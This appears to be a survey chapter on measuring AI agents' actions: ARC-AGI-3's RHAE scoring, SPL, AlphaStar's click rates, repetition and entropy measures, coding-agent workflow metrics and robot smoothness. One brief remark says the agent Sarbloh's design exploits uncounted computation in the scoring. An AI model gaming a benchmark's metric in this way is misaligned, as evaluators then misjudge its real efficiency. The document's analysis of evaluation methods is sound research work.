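Banwait reports that an agent called Sarbloh needed a median of 0.77 times the human number of actions in the public ARC-AGI-3 games. That run cleared 143 of 183 levels, and the other 40 have no completed action count. The median therefore shows that Sarbloh is economical when it succeeds, but not that it needs 23% fewer actions than people in general.

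### Why a run may be long

In some long runs, an agent uses most of its actions to find out how the game works. ARC Prize calls this exploration and distinguishes it from execution, the actions that carry out a plan. StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition, eventually learned what it could click on. To estimate how many actions exploration adds, *ARC-AGI-3* compares the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game with the best results from people's first attempts. An agent that has learned a game should avoid most of these extra actions on its second attempt.

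An agent can also take extra actions to check its work. If the booking agent in Anthropic's example had checked the database before confirming the flight, it would have taken one more action and been more reliable. A developer who rewards short runs may train the agent to skip this check.

Other long runs come from confusion. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in several formats. The model made 200 to 300 moves, repeatedly hit walls, and failed when it received the screen as a grid of 4,096 numbers. It succeeded in 12 to 24 moves when it received an image of the same screen. It needed 12 moves when it also had a description of the objects, and 6 when it could write Python as well, compared with about 10 for people.

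Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, limits these agents. But the experiment ran only one trial per format, and the last improvement came from giving the model a way to compute its route. Han and colleagues replaced images with grids of numbers in the full VISTA harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well but took slightly more actions. A number grid may therefore be a serious handicap only when the rest of the harness gives the model little help.

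In survival tasks, longer runs are better, so an agent in ForageWorld that lasts 5,000 steps has outperformed one that a predator catches after 50. The step limit censors the best runs rather than the worst, and the average understates how long the most capable agents would have survived. In Bates and colleagues' cyber-defence simulations, every episode lasted 100 steps, so sequence length carried no information.

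Short runs can be equally ambiguous. Tomas Engine, an entry in the ARC-AGI-3 preview competition, used only 79 actions, but it often crashed and completed just one level.

### Success weighted by path length

A count of 40 actions might be excellent for one task and terrible for another. Dividing a reference length by the agent's length puts tasks on a common scale. The standard measure of this kind comes from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, who wanted to make studies of robot navigation comparable. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, is

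SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the shortest possible distance to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. The maximum in the denominator keeps the ratio from exceeding 1.

For the lever box, the formula uses the number of actions instead of distance. The shortest solution is 3 actions. Agent 1 has eight perfect runs, so its SPL is 8/10 = 0.80. Agent 2 has six perfect runs and two that score 3/4, so its SPL is 7.5/10 = 0.75.

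SPL scores every failed run as zero, which is also the value the ratio would approach if the agent took longer and longer to succeed. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to guess how a run cut off at the step limit would have ended. A higher limit could still turn some zeros into positive scores.

Anderson and colleagues require the agent to signal that it has finished. If it reaches the goal and then leaves, the run fails. The 2026 navigation survey describes an "oracle" success rate, which counts a run as successful if the agent was close enough to the goal at any moment. A large gap between this rate and the ordinary success rate suggests that the agent can find the goal but often fails to stop there.

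Like other combined scores, SPL can give the same value to different agents. An agent that takes the shortest path in half its runs and fails in the rest scores 0.5, as does one that always succeeds but travels twice the necessary distance. Anderson and colleagues recommend SPL as the main measure but encourage researchers to report others too, including the distribution of the ratio across runs and the distance remaining at the end.

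The shortest path can also be too demanding a reference, because an agent without a map has to explore an unfamiliar building to find its way. Anderson and colleagues considered 0.5 a good score in reasonably complex, unfamiliar surroundings, and suggested testing people to find out what scores to expect.

Distance is also a poor measure of effort for some robots. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that an alternative, success weighted by number of actions, penalises needless turning on the spot. That measure still uses the shortest path as its reference. The paper proposes using the fastest path the particular robot could follow instead.

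### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

SPL inspired the scoring of ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the shortest path with a human reference and squares the ratio. If people need h actions for a level and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The benchmark's measure is relative human action efficiency (RHAE). An agent that matches the human action count scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

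The cap of 1.15 keeps a single exceptional level from dominating the score. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of an agent that finds a 2-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions. An agent reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than people, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the text gives 115% as the maximum. Han and colleagues apply the cap after squaring, as above.

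Later levels count for more, because the first is a tutorial that an agent can sometimes pass by luck. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a five-level game in which an agent completes the first four. The weights add up to 15 and the completed levels account for 10, so the agent's score cannot exceed 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used. The total score is the average of the game scores.

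Scoring each level separately keeps the longest levels from dominating the score. In the VISTA experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol took 1,135 actions in the game ls20, compared with 776 for the human reference. Squaring the ratio of these totals would give 47%, but its actual score was 75.03. Most of the extra actions must have come from levels that together made up a modest share of the score's weight.

The official harness stops an agent once it has used five times the human action count on a level. At that point, success would earn only (1/5)², or 4%, so *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible. That reasoning leaves out the later levels, which are worth more and which an agent stopped on level 2 never gets to play. When Han and colleagues raised the limits to 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.32 to 51.66. Because both limits changed, the action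 limit may account for only part of the gain.

### The change of human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 with a stricter scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that the maximum score for a level was 100%. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and raised the maximum to 115%.

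ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. The first is luck. In at least one level, players made an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. A baseline set by a near-perfect run penalised everyone who had chosen wrongly. The second reason is that one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent game.

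Suppose an agent uses 10% fewer actions than people on the first four levels of a five-level game, and 20% more on the last. It scores 89.8% if level scores are capped at 100%, and 99.8% if they are capped at 115%, because the surplus from the first four levels then offsets nearly all of the shortfall on the last.

The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, according to ARC Prize. All scores at the time were below 1%, so this was not a small change relative to them. The published score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rose from 0.37% to 0.40%.

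The new baseline is still more demanding than "median player" suggests, because it is the upper median of only the people who completed the level. The selection effect described earlier therefore applies to the human data too. If ten people try a level and four finish it, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. In the game bp35, only 2 of 14 players finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, so a model can match an average person with a score well below 100%.

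### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch scored below 1%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that one model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

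OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on the same two features. The company argues that the official harness made the model work out each game again after every action. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if every customer can use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but was satisfied as long as developers reported the settings and cost clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

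In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the model's maximum reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%; the 99.9% score came from a lower setting. Astra completed nearly every level, so excluding its failures can hardly have improved these figures. ARC Prize describes Astra as having used fewer actions than "the median tested human", but ARC Prize's baseline for each level excludes people who failed it.

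Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people or better, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to separate people from machines, with AI needing far more exploration even when it succeeded, but it now sees a more binary pattern. Sarbloh's results fit this pattern, since it used few actions on the levels it cleared and left 40 levels uncleared.

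In the VISTA harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on RHAE in every public game, although it used 80% as many actions as humans in one game and 20% in another. RHAE no longer distinguishes agents well at this level of performance, so Han and colleagues report total actions as well as scores.

### Objections to the scoring

Critics complained at launch that squaring makes the score hard to interpret, because a low percentage could mean that an agent completed few levels or that it completed many inefficiently. Squaring can also change the ranking of two agents, for example when one completes all five levels of a game with twice the human number of actions and the other matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck.

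| Scoring rule | All five levels, twice the actions | Three levels, human efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 5 | 3 |
| Weighted score, plain ratio | 50% | 40% |
| Weighted score, squared ratio | 25% | 40% |

Anyone who needs a task finished would choose the first agent, but the squared score favours the second.

*ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring by arguing that half marks for taking twice as many actions as a human would be too generous and would blur the difference between near-human and much worse performance. Squaring also makes it harder to score by brute force. These are good reasons to penalise inefficiency heavily, but they do not show that the exponent should be 2 rather than 1.5. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of levels completed alongside the score, and ARC Prize distinguished the two in the preview competition. The exponent now matters mainly for middling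 agents, because a model that uses fewer actions than the human on 96% of levels would do well with any exponent.

The other main objection is that RHAE does not count internal reasoning. An agent that considers thousands of possible moves before making one gets the same action count as an agent that sees the answer immediately. Banwait points out that uncounted computation and a squared penalty together strongly favour planning over trial and error, and Sarbloh's design exploits this. The Decoder cautions that the scoring does not measure people and machines on the same scale.

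ARC Prize replies that action efficiency measures how much experience of an environment an agent needed, while other benchmarks that report efficiency usually measure computing cost. ARC Prize reports cost separately. Astra's run cost $26,098 in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning, or about $475 per game if that covers the 55 semi-private games. Human testers received roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize notes that most of this pays for people's time, and estimates that the energy their brains use would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity.

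This is a convincing defence of the action count as a measure of experience, but it is less convincing as support for the broader claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that one measure can stand for data, time, computing and risk together. Astra used less experience than people but far more money. Extra reasoning does not always add to the expense, either. With reasoning turned off, Astra's run in the Standard harness cost $49,791 and scored only 35.2%.

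Internal computation can also include tools that the human testers did not have. In another harness, Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move, and none of this counts as an action. ARC Prize says that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and it treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

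### AlphaStar's actions per minute

In real-time games, where players can act at any moment, evaluators often report actions per unit of time instead of a total. An average rate can hide short bursts, as it did with DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Fast, accurate clicking is a large advantage in StarCraft II because players must manage an economy and direct many units in battle.

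AlphaStar beat two professional players in test matches. In an announcement quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged around 280 actions per minute, significantly fewer than the professionals, but that its actions might be more precise. The comparison suggested that AlphaStar had won by strategy rather than speed.

The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an independent analysis which found that AlphaStar had exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second. Such bursts have almost no effect on a game's average. Five seconds at 1,000 actions per minute is about 83 actions, compared with 23 at the usual 280. The extra 60 actions would raise the average for a ten-minute game by only 6 actions per minute, but they could be enough to win a decisive battle.

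The professionals' averages were also misleading. One professional held down rapid-fire keys that issued the same command many times, and players often exclude such repeats when they calculate "effective" actions. DeepMind later added a note to its chart explaining this and acknowledging that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than either professional's.

Comparing peak rates is not enough either. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that a fair comparison would also consider mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, and control of the game's camera. AlphaStar lost the final live match, which it played without its zoomed-out view of the map, so the camera may have mattered a great deal.

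Scientific American reported that DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before it played on public servers in July 2019. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on this later version, the limits kept its peak action rates substantially below those of human players.

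## Repetition and the mix of actions within one run

Two runs of the same length can contain different behaviour. In the lever box, both agents' failed runs last ten actions and earn no reward, but Agent 1 presses one lever ten times while Agent 2 tries three different pairs. Repetition rates and the mix of actions distinguish these failures.

### Repetition rates

The repetition rate is the share of actions, after the first, that the agent had already taken earlier in the run. If a run has T actions and d of them are distinct, then

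repetition rate = (T − d) / (T − 1)

The denominator is T − 1 because the first action cannot be a repeat. Agent 1's failed run has one distinct action, so its rate is 9/9, or 1.0. Agent 2's has four, so its rate is 6/9, or 0.67.

The consecutive repetition rate counts only actions identical to the one immediately before it. Agent 1 scores 9 out of 9 and Agent 2 scores 0 out of 9.

An agent can also loop through several actions without ever repeating one immediately. Suppose a third agent failed by pressing C B D over and over. Its consecutive repetition rate would be 0, the same as Agent 2's. One way to detect the loop is to treat each pair of neighbouring actions as a single item and calculate the repetition rate of the pairs. A run of ten actions has nine overlapping pairs.

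| Measure | Agent 1: A A A A A A A A A A | Agent 2: C B D A C D B A D C | Looping agent: C B D C B D C B D C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct actions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Repetition rate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Consecutive repetition rate | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct pairs | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Repetition rate of pairs | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |

Agent 2 never repeats a pair, while the looping agent uses the same three throughout.

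### The number of available actions

A rate of 0.67 is the lowest possible for ten actions with only four to choose from, even though it looks high. An agent that pressed buttons at random would average 0.69. Over 100 actions, the lowest possible rate would be 96/99, or 0.97, so almost any long run in the lever box would look repetitive. In a game where the agent can click on any of 4,096 squares, it could make 100 clicks without repeating one.

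A repetition rate therefore means little without the size of the action set and the length of the run. If K actions are available and the run has at least K actions, the rate can be rescaled as (K − d)/(K − 1), which gives 1 for Agent 1 and 0 for Agent 2. However, an agent that tried every button once and then pressed A for the rest of the run would also score 0. Comparing the repetition rate with that of a random agent is often more useful.

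### Repeating an action in a changed situation

Repeating an action is often the right thing to do. In *AgentQuest*, a framework for testing language-model agents, Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent may have to go left repeatedly to get through a maze, where each move takes it somewhere new.

In the lever box, Agent 2 presses D three times, each time after a different pair of levers, so each press tests something new. Agent 1's presses after the first have no effect.

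To reflect this difference, an analyst can count an action as a repeat only if the agent took it before in the same situation. Here, the situation is the sequence of levers since the last reset, ignoring immediate repeats. Agent 2 then has only one repeat, its final C, so its rate falls from 0.67 to 0.11. Agent 1's rate is 0.89 and the looping agent's is 0.78.

This works only if the analyst knows everything relevant about the situation. An agent that sends the same request to an overloaded server three times may appear stuck, even though the server could recover at any moment.

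### Actions written as free text

Gioacchini and colleagues score how similar each action is to earlier ones, from 0 to 1, and count the action as a repeat if any score reaches a chosen threshold. An exact comparison would miss most of the repetition, because a language model can phrase the same action in many ways.

The worked example is Mastermind, in which an agent guesses a four-digit code and learns how many digits are correct and how many are in the right place. The agent guesses 1234, 2143, 1234 and 5618. With a threshold of 1, only the third guess counts as a repeat, so the repetition rate is 1/3. With a threshold of 0.5, the second guess also counts, because the text-matching function in the example gives 1234 and 2143 a similarity of 0.5. The rate doubles to 2/3, even though 2143 is a sensible guess for an agent that has just learned that one of its digits is in the wrong place.

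Gioacchini and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 instances of each of four tasks, with a limit of 60 steps. They also measured progress, for example by the share of Mastermind digits in the right place.

| Task | Success rate | Progress | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (finding and using objects in a text world) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Mastermind | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
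| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Sudoku | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

In Mastermind, the agent rarely repeated itself during the first 22 steps and got about half the digits right. It then began to repeat old guesses and stopped making progress. The researchers added a memory that prompted the agent for a new guess whenever it repeated an old one. Repetition fell to zero and the success rate rose to 60%. That was only two more wins in 15 games, but in a larger test of 60 games, success rose from 43% to 62%.

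The lateral-thinking puzzles are riddles that the agent solves by asking yes-or-no questions. Much of the repetition in these puzzles was useful, because the agent narrowed down the answer by changing one detail of a question at a time. The same memory with a loose threshold might have blocked these questions. Sudoku had a lower repetition rate than Mastermind but no successes, so a low rate does not guarantee competence.

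### Entropy of the action distribution

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The formula is the same as for input entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, but pᵢ is now the share of actions of type i. Dividing by ln K, the largest possible value for K available actions, scales the entropy to between 0 and 1.

In its failed run, Agent 2 pressed C and D three times each and A and B twice each. The entropy of this run is 1.37, which gives a normalized entropy of 0.99 when divided by ln 4. The normalized entropy is 0 for Agent 1's failed run and 0.79 for the looping run.

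Some researchers divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of actions the agent actually used. The looping run would then also score 0.99, because it spreads its presses almost evenly over three buttons. An agent that alternated between A and B forever would score the maximum of 1.

Entropy doesn't depend on the order of actions, so A A A B B B has the same entropy as A B A B A B. It also doesn't depend on which actions are common, so a programmer who spends 80% of the time reading code and 20% testing it has the same entropy as one who does the reverse.

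### Workflow measures for coding agents

In the largest of these studies, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs in which agents had to fix problems in real code repositories. The runs came from 125 agent configurations built on 117 models.

Comparing their actions directly would have been misleading, because different harnesses provide different tools. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic harness and 92% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote a program that sorts every command into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading a file or running tests. They then calculated six measures:

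- Operational actions: all attempted tool calls except the final submission, including malformed ones.
- Exploration share: the share of executed actions that browse, search or read the repository.
- Non-test writes: changes to files other than tests, with no sign of failure.
- Test invocations: the number of times the agent runs a recognised test framework.
- Consecutive repeated failures: failed commands that repeat the failed command immediately before.
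- Unproductive tail: the number of actions after the last non-test write or passing test, whichever is later, again without the submission.

If command A fails twice, B fails once, A succeeds and then A fails again, the run has one consecutive repeated failure. This definition is narrow, since an agent that alternated between two failing commands throughout a run would score zero, as the looping agent does on consecutive repetition.

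The unproductive tail can also penalize careful agents, because reviewing changes after the last passing test lengthens the tail even if the review is worthwhile. In a run with no writes and no passing tests, every action belongs to the tail.

Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents to find out whether equally successful agents work differently. The agents in each pair used the same harness but different models, had success rates within one percentage point of each other, and had at least 50 tasks in common. They also split each agent's runs in half at random and compared the halves to see how often chance alone produces a difference.

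| Measures that differ | Pairs of different agents | Two halves of one agent's runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 100% | 30.5% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 100% | 6.4% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 96.7% | 0.8% |

Nearly a third of the random splits produced a difference on a single measure, so one such difference would be weak evidence, but differences on three measures are much harder to explain by chance. But two agents with the same overall success rate may have solved different tasks, which could explain some of the differences.

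Three case studies avoid this problem because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved the task in all five attempts. In one, Opus averaged 67.2 actions and Sol 11.6. Opus made 25.4 exploration and reading actions and Sol 4.6, but they explored at similar rates, 38 and 40 times per 100 actions. They differed more in testing, with about 10 and 40 test invocations per 100 actions. This is partly because Sol did more with each command. It read up to 800 lines of a file at once, while Opus limited a search to 20 results.

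The measures also give some idea of how agents use extra reasoning. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the effort setting of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. Exploration and reading accounted for 55% of the increase. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the final write rose from 13% to 67%. The number of test invocations and the unproductive tail did not clearly change, so the extra actions do not seem to be aimless activity at the end of the run.

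These results depend on the accuracy of the sorting program. Badertdinov and Golubev checked it on 500 actions against labels on which at least five of six language models agreed. It matched 82% of the labels for the main type of action but only 69% for the type of edit. The check did not involve human reviewers and did not test the repeated-failure and unproductive-tail measures, which depend on sequences of actions.

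In another experiment, the researchers tried to recognise 16 agent configurations from their behaviour in unfamiliar programming languages. They identified the right configuration 87.5% of the time using the shares of ten types of action, compared with 6.25% by chance. Using entropy and the rate of switching between types, they were right 36.3% of the time. Agents differ mostly in which actions they prefer, and entropy doesn't capture this.

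### Distinct clicks during exploration

In an unfamiliar environment, the number of different things an agent tries may matter more than how often it repeats them. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 517 people and five language models explore 43 small grid worlds without any reward, and then tested what each had learned. People scored far higher than the models.

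One statistic is the number of distinct squares clicked during exploration. In the environment with the largest gap, people clicked 75.7 distinct squares on average and the models clicked between 7.0 and 23.3. In another environment, the figures were 55.0 for people and 5.3 to 15.7 for the models.

People clicked more distinct squares than every model in only about two-thirds of the environments, according to Warrier and colleagues' table, although they write that this happened in every environment. In one environment, people clicked a single square on average, while the models clicked between 2.0 and 11.3. Clicking may have been pointless there, and Warrier and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on actions that have an effect.

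Run length also complicates the comparison. Counting each square once removes repeated clicks, but a longer run still gives more chances to try new squares, and the human and model runs differed in length by a factor of about ten. Counting the distinct squares in, say, the first 20 clicks would be fairer. The models are from 2025, and each attempted each problem only once.

Measuring what the actions revealed is more informative. Each environment is a program with rules that take effect under certain conditions, and Warrier and colleagues calculated the share of these rules that each participant triggered at least once. People triggered 92.5% and the models between 69.3% and 82.5%. For four of the five models, triggering more rules had a modest but significant correlation with higher test scores (0.31 to 0.40).

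After resetting an environment to its starting state, people also tended to replay much of what they had just done, perhaps with one change to see what difference it made. The models mostly did not do this. Warrier and colleagues scored the similarity of the actions before and after each reset from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. A measure of wasted effort based on a plain repetition rate would include this apparent experimenting.

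People's actions were also more predictable than the models' by the end of exploration, which Warrier and colleagues interpret as a sign of purposeful behaviour. But Agent 1's ten presses of A are perfectly predictable, so predictability has to be interpreted alongside what the agent has learned or achieved.

### Smoothness and low-motion failure in robots

A robot arm's actions are lists of numbers, such as target angles for its joints. Two commands are almost never identical, so a repetition rate would be close to zero for nearly every run. Researchers measure how much the commands change instead. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, use three quantities, where aₜ is the command at step t:

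- Change: aₜ − aₜ₋₁
- Acceleration: aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂
- Jerk: aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃

They average the size of each quantity over a run, and lower values mean smoother control. The table gives invented target positions for a single joint.

| Behaviour | Commands | Mean change | Mean acceleration | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves steadily | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shakes | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
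| Stays still | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The motionless robot gets the best possible score on all three. Mai and colleagues identify such cases by counting low-motion failures, which are failed runs whose mean change is below a threshold. They compared three models on RoboTwin2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. π0.5 chooses actions directly from camera images and instructions. LingBot-VA first predicts what will happen next. FastWAM learned to make such predictions in training but does not make them when it acts.

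| Model | Success rate | Low-motion failures, share of all runs | Acceleration in successes / failures | Change in successes / failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 81.6% | 6.1% | 0.017 / 0.033 | 0.030 / 0.035 |
| FastWAM | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0.021 / 0.022 | 0.060 / 0.031 |
| π0.5 | 44.3% | 53.0% | 0.016 / 0.014 | 0.058 / 0.034 |

π0.5 fails most often, yet it looks like the best-controlled robot if judged by acceleration alone. Mai and colleagues attribute its low acceleration to stalled runs, since 95% of its failures are low-motion. Stalling cannot be the whole explanation, because π0.5 also has the lowest acceleration when it succeeds. They note that switching plans early can cause a jump, and that π0.5 completes each batch of 32 planned actions before planning again, while FastWAM replans after 24.

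"Low-motion" may also be misleading. About 25% of each model's successful runs fall below the threshold, which suggests that the researchers set it separately for each model. The commands in π0.5's failures changed slightly more per step, on average, than those in LingBot-VA's successes. In many of these failures, the robot may therefore be moving less than π0.5 normally needs, rather than standing still.

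How to interpret a low mean change also depends on the type of command. In RoboTwin2.0, a command gives a position, so a robot that repeats it stays where it is. Commands in LIBERO, the other benchmark in the study, give a movement, so a robot that repeats one keeps moving at a steady speed, and a low mean change could describe an arm in smooth motion.

Mai and colleagues conclude that smoothness is most informative when success rates are high or nearly equal. In LIBERO, the models FastWAM and X-VLA succeeded in 95.3% and 95.8% of runs, but X-VLA's mean acceleration was 2.5 times as high. FastWAM's smoother motion did not mean much more careful handling, because both models disturbed the wrong objects by similar amounts.

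### Imitation learners that copy their last action

Some agents repeat themselves because of how they learned. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who brakes at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. If the recording has 50 steps of braking followed by 50 of accelerating, an agent that always predicts the previous action is right 98 times out of 99, but on the road it would never move off.

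The agent can work out the previous action by comparing recent images, so giving it more history can make it better at predicting recorded actions but worse at driving.

A consecutive repetition rate would not reveal the problem, because the expert repeats actions just as often. Wen and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict each action from the previous nine, once for the expert and once for the imitator. The imitator was easier to predict in all six simulated control tasks. For a hopping robot, its prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn less reward.

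With only six tasks, this correlation is suggestive at best, and cause and effect could run in either direction. A walking robot that copies its last action may fall over, but one that has fallen for another reason may also produce very predictable actions afterward. The clearest evidence of copying comes from the recordings. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some imitators in another task never started moving.

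## Repeatability: whether the same agent acts the same way twice

Repeatability is how similar an agent's action sequences are across attempts at the same task. It has little to do with repetition within an attempt. For example, Agent 1 in the lever box opens the door eight times, each time by pressing A B D, so its successes are perfectly repeatable even though it never presses the same button twice in any of them.

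The eight successes of each lever-box agent give 28 pairs of runs to compare.

### Five ways to compare runs

The strictest measure is the chance that two runs match exactly. Agent 2's successes consist of three runs of A B D, two of B C D, two of A A B D and one of C A D, so 5 of the 28 pairs match (0.18). An analyst who considers pressing A twice the same as pressing it once can first collapse immediate repeats, which turns A A B D into A B D and raises the number of matching pairs to 11 (0.39). Exact matching ignores the size of a difference, so one extra press counts as much as a completely different solution.

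Edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer run puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer run

A B D becomes A A B D with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Turning A B D into B C D takes a deletion and an insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Agent 2's average similarity over all 28 pairs is 0.54. Edit distance doesn't measure what the actions do, so A B D is as similar to B A D, which fails, as it is to B C D, which opens the door.

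Jensen–Shannon divergence compares only how often each action occurs. If P and Q are the shares of each action in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2. The divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for runs with no action in common, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity. A B D and B C D have a similarity of 0.67, and Agent 2's average is 0.78. Order has no effect, so A B D and B A D get a perfect score even though only one of them opens the door.

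The step of first divergence is the first position where two runs differ. Of Agent 2's 23 mismatched pairs, 17 diverge at the first press and six at the second. This measure ignores everything after that step. For example, A B D and A A B D diverge at the second press, although both end in B D.

*GraphACM* instead compares actions only where two runs were in the same state. In the lever box, this can again mean that the same levers have been pressed since the last reset, ignoring immediate repeats. At the start, 11 of the 28 pairs of Agent 2's runs choose the same lever. After that, whenever two runs reach the same state, they act the same way next, apart from the extra press of A. Agent 2's variation therefore comes almost entirely from its choice of first lever, which none of the other averages would show.

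To score a whole task, *GraphACM* multiplies the agreement in each state by the number of runs that reached it, adds up the results and divides by the total number of actions. A state that only one run reached counts as zero. If a run returns to a state, only its last action there counts. Agent 2 scores (8 × 0.39 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 2) / 26, or 0.66.

| Measure | Agent 1's successes | Agent 2's successes | What it ignores |
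|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.18 | The size of a difference |
| Edit similarity | 1.00 | 0.54 | What the actions do |
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | 1.00 | 0.78 | Order |
| First divergence | None | Press 1 in 17 pairs, press 2 in 6 | Everything after the split |
| Agreement in matched states | 1.00 | 0.66 | Earlier actions in a state the run returns to |

These figures leave out failed runs. With all ten runs, 29 of Agent 1's 45 pairs of runs match exactly, so its score falls from 1 to 0.64. Reports of repeatability should therefore specify whether they include failures.

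### Types of action and their order

Rabanser and colleagues applied Jensen–Shannon similarity and edit similarity to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times.

Agents were much more consistent in which types of action they used than in the order they used them. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and regard it as a limitation in how current agents plan.

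The direction of this result follows from the definitions, because two runs cannot share more actions in the same order than they share in any order. Edit similarity can therefore never be higher than Jensen–Shannon similarity. Agent 2 shows the same gap, with 0.54 for order and 0.78 for frequencies, although nothing is wrong with its planning in those eight runs. Only the size of the gap can be informative. One way to judge its size would be to shuffle the actions within each run and recalculate the edit similarity. If shuffling made little difference, the agents' order of actions would be close to random.

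Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

### Tools and their arguments

An agent that calls software tools has to choose both a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the repeatability of each choice separately. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, which produced 1,140 traces. The tasks included scheduling a meeting and totalling the value of an inventory. The ten simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

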